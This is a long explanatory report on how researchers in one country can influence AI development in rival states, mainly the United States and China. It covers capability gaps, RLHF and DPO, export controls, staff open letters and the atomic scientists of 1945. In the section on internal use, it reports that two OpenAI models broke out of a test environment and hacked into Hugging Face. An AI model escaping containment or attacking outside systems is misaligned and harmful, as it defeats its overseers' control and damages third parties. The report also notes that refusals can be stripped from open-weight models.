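# How far researchers in one country can influence AI development in rival states

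## The question, the rival programmes and what counts as influence

Researchers in one country influence AI development in a rival state when something they produce, such as a training method, a safety test or a warning, changes what developers there build or what the government there permits. Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models are in two rival states, the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system from one jurisdiction may do damage in a rival one, so neither state can manage the risk alone.

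Suppose a researcher at an American laboratory finds a training method that makes a model much less likely to help a user build a biological weapon, and her company adopts it. Her work might also affect a model being trained in Beijing or Hangzhou, since engineers everywhere read the same papers, but a Chinese company answers to a government with aims of its own. Neither consideration is enough to establish whether her work has any influence there without a good deal of further evidence.

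A rival programme is the AI development, including that of private companies, in a state that competes with one's own for military, economic or political advantage. A research community is a group of researchers who share problems, methods and places of publication, whether they work for companies, universities or governments. Either of two such communities can influence the other, and describing this as influence is not a judgement about whose values are better.

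### The rival programmes

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese developers into large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of startups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. Moonshot AI is another startup. Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, Moonshot and Z.ai in Beijing. Most Chinese developers release their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, estimates that the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI.

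In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and works with companies on good practice, but it does not license anything. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says that President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to evaluate the leading Chinese models. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American firms may export. In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on rules for public AI services, and a national standards committee, TC260, writes technical requirements. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparative work that contrasts an American approach built on prohibitions with a Chinese one that requires licences for certain systems.

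Russia matters here as a military power. It has built no frontier AI model in recent years, but it has nuclear weapons. American dealings with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons also provide cases old enough for historians to see how they ended.

### How far apart the leading models are

The best Chinese models perform about as well as the best American models did seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and the Chinese lag has varied from four to fourteen months. Newer government tests fall on either side of the seven-month average. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. CAISI estimated a gap of about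 eight months for DeepSeek's V4.

The gap looks small when measured by performance. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent. Epoch AI's data show that two models can have similar scores and still be half a year apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scores 145.05 on the index, 3.5 percent below the 150.34 of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released the month before. But OpenAI had released o3, which scores 146.76, in April, almost seven months before Kimi K2 Thinking. The lag in months is the more useful measure for judging who could have learned from whom.

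The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers have lost access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. The article cites an Epoch AI comparison of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but this support is narrower than it looks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the same range for that model, but only for cyber capabilities and against closed models in general. A better reason to think that seven months is too low is that Epoch AI dates models by public release, and American companies often use their strongest models internally for months beforehand. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to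 the American lead for this reason.

American policymakers do not necessarily act on such numbers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people in Washington have kept believing China is catching up while evaluations kept showing a lag. What Americans are willing to share may depend as much on their fear of a close race as on how close the race actually is.

### Alignment methods, safeguards and severe risks

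An alignment method trains a model to behave as its developer intends, whatever that intention is. Developers can use the same method to train a model to refuse requests for a nerve-agent recipe or questions about a political leader.

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text. Human raters mark which of two of its answers to the same prompt they prefer. The engineers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so equal scores give even odds, and the odds for A rise as its score increases relative to B's. The engineers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores, usually with a penalty if it drifts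 too far from its starting point. The developer decides what the raters should prefer, which the mathematics doesn't specify, and sets it out in their instructions.

RLHF also makes a model more useful to customers. Bucknall and colleagues give it as an example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that improving safety also improves performance. A company can therefore adopt RLHF without caring about safety, which makes it harder to claim that the technique's spread to China (covered in a later section) shows that developers there were persuaded by ideas about safety.

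Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful acts. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards were patchy. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for software flaws without any malicious framing. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison and more often than the American ones. These results are for the model as Z.ai trained it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove the refusals, whereas a company that keeps the parameters on its own servers also keeps control of the filters.

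Severe risks are large-scale harm through AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, or through loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use, and loss of control as a kind of malfunction. The distinction matters between rivals because a government may well want a model that excels at cyberattack, provided that its own services direct it, but would probably have no use for a model that nobody can stop.

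### Five steps from a laboratory to a rival's model

The American researcher's method has to get through five steps before it changes anything in Beijing or Hangzhou.

1. It leaves her institution. Her employer, and in some fields her government, has to let the work out. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve security-sensitive information, so some of the most relevant safety work may stay at home.
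2. It reaches people on the other side who could use it, and they understand it well enough to reproduce it. A paper may not be enough, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with those who already have it.
3. The Chinese developer adopts it. That takes engineers' time and computing power that the company could spend on something else, and it may make the model slower or less helpful. This is the safety cost, often called the alignment tax.
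4. It still works under the adopter's aims. A developer may keep the technique and change the target, so that a method for blocking weapons advice ends up blocking political speech and little else.
5. It changes what the developer builds or what the regulator permits, compared with what would have happened anyway.

A contribution has no effect if it fails at any one of these five steps. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, given success at the steps before it, the chance of getting through all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent is invented, but the arithmetic shows why a contribution can look promising at every step and still probably have no effect. For the same reason, more effort on one step may be wasted. If a Chinese team has read and admired a paper but has no computing power to spare for it, a second paper will not help.

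Real cases are less orderly than the list. A method can reach a company through a publication, shared code and a newly hired engineer at once, so closing one route leaves the others open. A regulator can also require engineers to use a method they had considered and rejected.

### Four results that are easy to confuse

When people say that an exchange with a rival "worked", they may mean any of four things.

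Awareness, meaning that experts or officials on the other side know of a problem or a method, is the easiest kind of influence to achieve, and there is plenty of evidence of it. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, acknowledged potential catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. China nominated a member of the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among its senior advisers. None of this is evidence of how any Chinese company trains its models. Nor are the official US-China talks on AI, to the extent that they have involved only discussion.

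Changed engineering practice means that developers train, test or release their models differently. Outsiders can check for some of these changes by testing the models, as CAISI did. Developers do not need official approval to make them, and often do not need to be worried about severe risks either, since a method that pleases customers will spread anyway.

A new rule can leave practice unchanged if it requires only what companies already do or if nobody enforces it. But when officials enforce a rule, it can change the conduct of every company in the country, including those whose engineers never heard of the research behind it.

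Restraint is much harder to obtain when a developer or government must give up something it wants, for instance by delaying a release, keeping a model's weights private or forgoing a military use. Such a decision is informative because commercial self-interest doesn't explain it. A company that is already behind can lose a lot by holding back. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) records that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American competitors had released newer models. Moonshot lost those places without delaying its model for extra safety testing, and a company that did delay would start from a lower rank.

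### Telling influence from its look-alikes

Influence is a change in what a rival state does that would have happened later, or not at all, without the researchers' contribution. It is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without that contribution, and several other processes produce similar evidence.

Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study policy diffusion, the spread of laws and programmes from one government to another. They commonly separate four mechanisms: learning from other governments' results, competition, imitation out of admiration or a wish to look respectable, and coercion. They also have to allow for governments that reached the same answer to the same problem without any contact. Anthropologists call this complication Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that similar customs in two societies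 might be separate inventions or copies of one.

Independent invention is a serious possibility in AI, because developers of similar systems run into similar problems. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, both government policies and company papers, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Their study was designed to measure agreement, not to show who learned from whom. Transparency towards users, for example, appears in both American and Chinese documents, but China can't have taken the idea from the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023, because Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms already required transparency in 2021. Some other foreign source may have inspired those rules.

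A company may make safety pledges to improve its reputation without acting on them. Zhipu, as Z.ai was then known, signed the companies' safety pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024, while the Chinese government did not join the statement by states. Zhipu may have signed out of conviction or to look trustworthy to foreign customers and investors. CAISI noted that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two years later, the company reported no results of its own on safeguards. Signing a pledge does not by itself count as influence, but adopting a practice does if it changes how a company trains its models, even if the company adopted it for appearances.

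Pressure is also different from influence through research. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips as American export controls tighten. The US government has changed what a Chinese developer does, and research contributions played no part in that change.

Four kinds of evidence help to separate these cases, and each has a weakness.

- Timing can refute a claim of influence, as with the rules of 2021, but it can seldom establish one. The seven-month lag makes this worse. A Chinese company whose model is as capable as last winter's American models will meet the problems that those models had, and it may solve them unaided. A safeguard that appears in Beijing half a year after it appeared in San Francisco is what borrowing would produce, and what independent work would produce too.
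- Citations prove that somebody knew of a work, which is awareness. Engineers cite generously in papers for international conferences. Regulations usually carry no references at all.
- Borrowed text is stronger, above all when the borrower has copied an arbitrary detail. Two teams might both decide to test whether a model helps with pathogens. They would hardly arrive at the same numerical threshold or the same odd phrase by chance.
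- Interviews can reach the reasons behind a decision, but an official may prefer to present a rule as home-grown, and a foreign researcher may be glad to take credit for it.

It sometimes helps to estimate directly what would have happened without the influence. ChinaTalk does this for capabilities, starting from work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and the institute estimates that distillation recovers about half of that for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk adds other ways of following closely, such as reading about methods and buying older training data at a discount, and concludes that China is six or seven months behind and would otherwise be 13 or 14. The figures are rough because they rely on scarce evidence from a few distillation experiments, but they estimate the right quantity,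 which is how much delay American work has saved a rival programme. A similar estimate for safety practice is much harder because there is no agreed scale for measuring, for example, whether a developer in Hangzhou began to refuse weapons questions a year sooner than it would have done alone.

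## What researchers can and cannot decide inside their own institutions

A researcher seldom decides alone whether her safety finding leaves the laboratory, even if she chose the project herself.

### Who takes each decision

The table gives the usual arrangement for five decisions between a finding and its release. It differs in detail from one institution to another.

| Decision | Company | University | State laboratory |
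|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of project | Research managers, who allocate staff and computing power | The professor, within what a funder will pay for | The director and the agency that pays |
| Internal use of a model or method | Executives, often on a safety team's advice | The research group, with an ethics board for some work | The director, under government security rules |
| Publication | Managers and lawyers | The authors, unless a contract gives a sponsor a say | Security reviewers |
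| Release of code or weights | Senior executives | The authors and the university's technology-transfer office | The agency that pays |
| Advice to government | Executives and policy staff; other employees speak for themselves | Any researcher, in her own name | Officials, mostly through internal channels |

A dispute at Google in 2020 shows how much researchers' freedom to publish can depend on their employer. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She objected and left. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. The paper still came out the next year because Emily Bender, who shared first authorship with Gebru, worked at the University of Washington and didn't need Google's permission. Companies also hold papers back for commercial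 reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

University researchers can publish more freely, but they cannot afford to train a frontier model. They study either the models companies let them use or open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

Staff at state laboratories may know the most about weapons risks and have the least freedom to publish it. Reviewers at Los Alamos and Livermore check papers for classified material before release. Civilian testers have more freedom, though politicians can reduce it. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, have begun reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's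 independence.

Outsiders usually learn about internal use of AI models only when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI said it had since deactivated and encrypted that model and cut off researchers' access to it (quoted in Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

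The US government can also override a company's decision to release a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks. Nolan adds that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner's office complained in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque. Semafor reported that administration officials then told companies they would not publish the review framework. According to Fortune (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits.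 A researcher at a company without access to the draft could not know which test results would lead officials to delay a model.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading American developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing development, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

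In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Nearly a quarter of them (267) withheld their names. The total later reached 1,386. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety at Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes a count in which 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. These percentages rely on rough staff totals from LinkedIn. xAI was the one conspicuous absence.

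OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had already raised the need to pace development with White House officials. Because the management of two companies already agreed with the statement, it is weak evidence that staff can change management's position. It does show that many people close to the work, at every level, expect to need a way to slow development that they do not currently have.

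The Decoder pointed out that the signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever become necessary but wanted a plan in case it did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could well destroy humanity, called the statement toned down. thezvi replied that so many people were able to sign because the wording was cautious.

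The request reached a divided White House. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, persuaded Trump in May to scrap an order for extended government review of AI models. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, later persuaded him to sign a slimmed-down version. The two kept meeting other officials almost daily to discuss safeguards, and White House staff regularly held calls with Altman and with Anthropic's executives. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk also had influence with the president, and they stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. In September, after lawmakers and some chief executives had called for a coordinated slowdown, Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong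 and smart president".

State politicians were more receptive. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to coordinate with each other. In Congress, the obstacle to a strong law is the president's veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. Some Republicans also want to act on AI, but an override would need at least 11 of them in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

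### Promises that a company can withdraw

Five months before its chief executive signed the statement, Anthropic weakened its commitment to slow down alone. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was voluntary, so the company could withdraw it. A researcher who had joined because of the pledge could argue against the change or resign.

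One argument for the new position is that if a competitor takes over the lead, a company that pauses alone loses a great deal and may not make anyone safer. The signatories asked for tools that would bind everyone for the same reason. A sceptic could reply that a promise to slow down together requires nothing of a company until the others agree.

Google's staff won a larger and longer-lasting concession. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025, more than six years after publishing the principles,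 Google removed the weapons clause. Two senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

In a similar conflict in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist the same pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. One company's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract, but if every leading developer had refused, the military would have had to accept the limits or use a weaker model.

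### Researchers in Chinese institutions

The Communist Party has a formal place inside Chinese employers, including private ones. Its constitution requires a party branch wherever three or more full members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. At public universities, the president works under the leadership of the party committee. It is hard to tell from outside how much a party branch affects research at a private AI company. The internet regulator's power is easier to see. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, a company has to file a model with the regulator before launching it in China. Rules in force since December 2023 also require institutions to set up ethics committees if their AI research involves sensitive areas, so a project may need approval before it starts.

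China Media Project argues that the party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists, and that Western observers overlook these constraints when they see familiar words in Chinese safety pledges. The argument is strongest for political topics. In sample test questions connected with the 2025 safety standards, for example, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. A researcher in Beijing would probably risk more by publishing a study of how models censor than one on how they might escape control.

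Researchers in China can discuss severe risks publicly, at least in the form that state institutions favour. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that one of the country's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in early 2025, which made it somewhat safer for scientists to say the same. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged loss of control as a risk but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

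China's limits on AI researchers have tightened most visibly on travel. In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites people familiar with the matter who said the authorities chose individuals for their importance to the country, not only their seniority. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that in September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules cover. If the accounts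 are accurate, a safety engineer who wants to attend a foreign workshop may need permission from an official whose main concern is technology leaking abroad.

In the first few years after ChatGPT's release, money was the more basic problem. A sceptical Chinese participant in online AI safety forums knew of only one group in the country doing technical alignment work. Its founder funded it himself and had failed to get money from Western non-profits. A 2017 law that puts foreign non-profits under police supervision probably made such funding harder to get. The only sizeable safety organisation the participant knew of was Concordia AI in Beijing, which focused on building up the field. The participant's colleagues found the subject interesting and said they might switch to it if a company paid well. The participant also thought that foreigners read too much into Beijing's guidelines. This account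 was one person's impression, and readers complained at the time that the writer gave no evidence for it.

AI safety in China now has its own institutions. In early 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) lists a new safety department at ByteDance and draft AI laws written by experts among the developments of autumn 2026. It now also covers safety funding as a separate subject. Concordia AI has an interest in showing that the field is growing, but outsiders can check whether a department or an association exists. It is much harder to find out whether the people in it can delay a release.

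No staff letter against a military contract has come to light at a Chinese developer. Staff there may still have objections, but they would have good reason to keep them private. Chinese programmers have protested publicly about working conditions. In 2019 they used the code-sharing site GitHub for a largely anonymous campaign against a 72-hour working week, and several Chinese browsers blocked the page. Two years later China's Supreme People's Court declared such hours illegal, though the government had its own reasons to act against technology companies that year.

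### American rules on papers and conferences

American export law is fairly generous about publication. The Commerce Department's regulations exempt most unclassified technology that its owner has published without limiting who may read it, as well as fundamental research that its authors are free to publish. But showing unpublished, controlled source code to a Chinese citizen in a Californian office counts as an export to China, unless that person has permanent residence in the United States. An American may therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished technique to a foreign colleague, even if publishing it would not require one. Few alignment methods are likely to be on the control list, but it is less clear whether tests of a model's ability to help make weapons are.

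The rules also depend on who receives the work. Cremean (2026) describes how the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 extends American jurisdiction overseas through catch-all controls on end users and end uses, the Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence, and a rule covering some foreign products made with American technology. A researcher who wants to collaborate with a Chinese laboratory therefore has to check the laboratory as well as the subject.

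Institutions often restrict more than the law demands. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many computing journals, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the ban within about a week, after the department told it that peer review could continue. In 2003 the Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, had told the same society that editing papers by authors in Iran required a licence. It reversed that ruling in 2004, but editors had been turning work away in the meantime.

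### China's export controls of autumn 2026

China has moved towards controlling models in much the same way. RANE noted in July that officials had met companies to discuss restricting exports and possibly treating leaks of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ministries had added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

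Under the draft rules, a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code, architecture or training methods if the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calculates that no released Chinese model took that many operations to train, since the largest training run used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3. The top-ten condition is the vaguest because the draft doesn't name a ranking body. The possible measures include safety performance, so a developer could need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world.

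Some of the listed technologies are themselves safety tools. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98 percent accuracy and recall, and certain AI methods for finding software vulnerabilities. Both would be useful to defenders abroad, and both would need an export licence.

The draft exempts listed AI technology that is already public through open-source release or an academic paper. Using a restricted model through an online service would not count as an export, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would. The ministry has suggested automatic licences for open-source projects, joint research that uses overseas resources, and work on international standards. Chinese researchers could therefore still discuss what they had already published, and they would have a reason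 to publish before collaborating.

Several points remain open.

- The status of a first release is unclear. The exemption covers technology that has already entered the public domain, which leaves doubt about the act of putting it there. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.
- The conveniences are still promises. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the revision, warned companies on 17 November that they could not yet rely on the exemptions or automatic licences.
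- Registration is already compulsory. Since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of any listed technology, including transfers under way on that date, and the ministry can add further kinds of transfer by notice.
- Separate rules may follow for open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may introduce tiered controls for them according to risk.

### The atomic scientists of 1945

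Few researchers have had better access to a government than the physicists behind the atomic bomb. In 1939, Leo Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb, and the American programme grew out of it. After Germany's defeat in 1945, Szilard and some of his colleagues at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory wanted to influence how the government used the weapon.

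A committee of seven under the chemist and physicist James Franck finished its report on 11 June 1945. The members argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. Franck took the report to Washington and left it with an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. The advisory committee's scientific panel, made up of J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, considered alternatives and reported on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

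Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, and he and 69 colleagues signed the final version, dated 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, when Truman was at the Potsdam conference. Truman almost certainly never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

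The scientists on the atomic bomb project had no vote in the decision, despite their expertise, and their messages went through an officer who disagreed with them. They were also divided, so the government could find scientific support for whichever course it chose. Trump is in a similar position when Altman and Amodei tell him one thing and Huang and Zuckerberg another. The comparison is limited because the army controlled the bomb project in wartime and Szilard could not legally go to the newspapers, whereas AI companies own their models and their staff can publish an open letter.

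### Insiders who changed a release or a policy

It would be easy to conclude that insiders achieve nothing. Project Maven already counts against that, and so do several other cases.

In February 2019 OpenAI's researchers held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because they feared people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. The company released progressively larger versions while studying misuse with outside partners, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of harm. Critics thought the fear exaggerated, and the delay lasted only nine months, but the researchers had still delayed a release on safety grounds when the field's habit was to publish at once.

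Five years later, one researcher helped to change what OpenAI's former staff could say about the company. Its exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. When journalists published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it. California has since given legal protection to staff at large developers who report catastrophic risks, and Wiblin sees signs that similar protection could win supermajorities in Congress. Employees who can speak freely give a second source of information to governments that otherwise depend on the companies.

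The company lost little by making these changes, in some cases only because keeping the old policy had become embarrassing. Scientists have occasionally won larger concessions from governments. In the autumn of 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have given the military considerable control over atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had failed to stop the bombing went to Washington to lobby against the bill, this time in public, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission in charge instead. But the same law also imposed strict secrecy, which prevented American physicists from sharing much of their work even with the British colleagues who had been at Los Alamos with them.

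## How methods, models and people cross borders

A training method can reach a rival developer through a paper, an engineer who changes jobs, or the answers of a finished model. Because Chinese companies publish fairly detailed technical reports with their open-weight models, outsiders can trace American alignment methods into Chinese products, and at least one Chinese method into American products.

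### RLHF in Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

RLHF started with simulated robots and video games. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips and asked in which one the program was behaving better. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain in *Security practices in AI development* that a reward model could then replace the human judges. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

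OpenAI then applied the idea to language models. Its InstructGPT paper of March 2022 gave a recipe that other companies could follow. First, people wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers fine-tuned the model on them so that it followed instructions instead of just continuing a text. In the RLHF stage that followed, people ranked several answers to each prompt, and engineers trained the model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017.

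Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained in much the same way as InstructGPT.

Within four months, Zhipu and Tsinghua University had released ChatGLM-6B and listed RLHF among its training methods. Later technical reports give more detail.

- Alibaba's Qwen team, in its first report (September 2023), cited both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper as the approaches it had followed, and it also used PPO. It called its chat models "highly competitive", particularly those trained with RLHF.
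- DeepSeek's first report on a language model (January 2024) describes a newer American method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In its V3 report that December, the team wrote "we employ the constitutional AI approach" and cited a 2022 paper from Anthropic, in which a model judges answers against written principles.
- Zhipu's report on the GLM-4 models (June 2024) attributes their alignment to "supervised fine-tuning and learning from human feedback".
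- Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 report (January 2025) credits InstructGPT as the inspiration for a reward model that the team trained on about 800,000 examples. Its job was to check answers to mathematics problems.

DPO, which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, keeps the human comparisons but drops the separate reward model. It uses RLHF's preference formula but replaces the score *r*(A) with β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)), and *r*(B) likewise. Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives answer A, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets how closely the model in training must stay to the starting model. Engineers adjust the model until the formula fits the raters' choices. Spelda and Stritecky note that developers can combine the methods, for instance using DPO for general preferences and reinforcement learning for mathematics.

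There is strong evidence here that American research changed Chinese engineering practice. The Chinese teams cited the papers, followed the same steps and, in Alibaba's case, used the same algorithm. It is harder to estimate how much time the papers saved them. ChatGPT showed that such an assistant was possible, and a Chinese company could have made some progress by fine-tuning on well-written answers alone.

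The papers did not cover everything. Zhipu's own account of RLHF, published in April 2024, dealt at length with practical difficulties such as unstable training runs and the tendency of reward models to favour long answers. OpenAI had become more secretive by then, and its GPT-4 report of March 2023 confirmed the use of RLHF but left out most details of training. Developers could still learn from Meta, which in July 2023 published a long description of how it had used RLHF on Llama 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

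### GRPO in American models

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a modification of PPO, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the model is likely to do on a prompt, and rewards answers that beat the estimate. The critic is typically about as large as the model, so it takes up a lot of memory.

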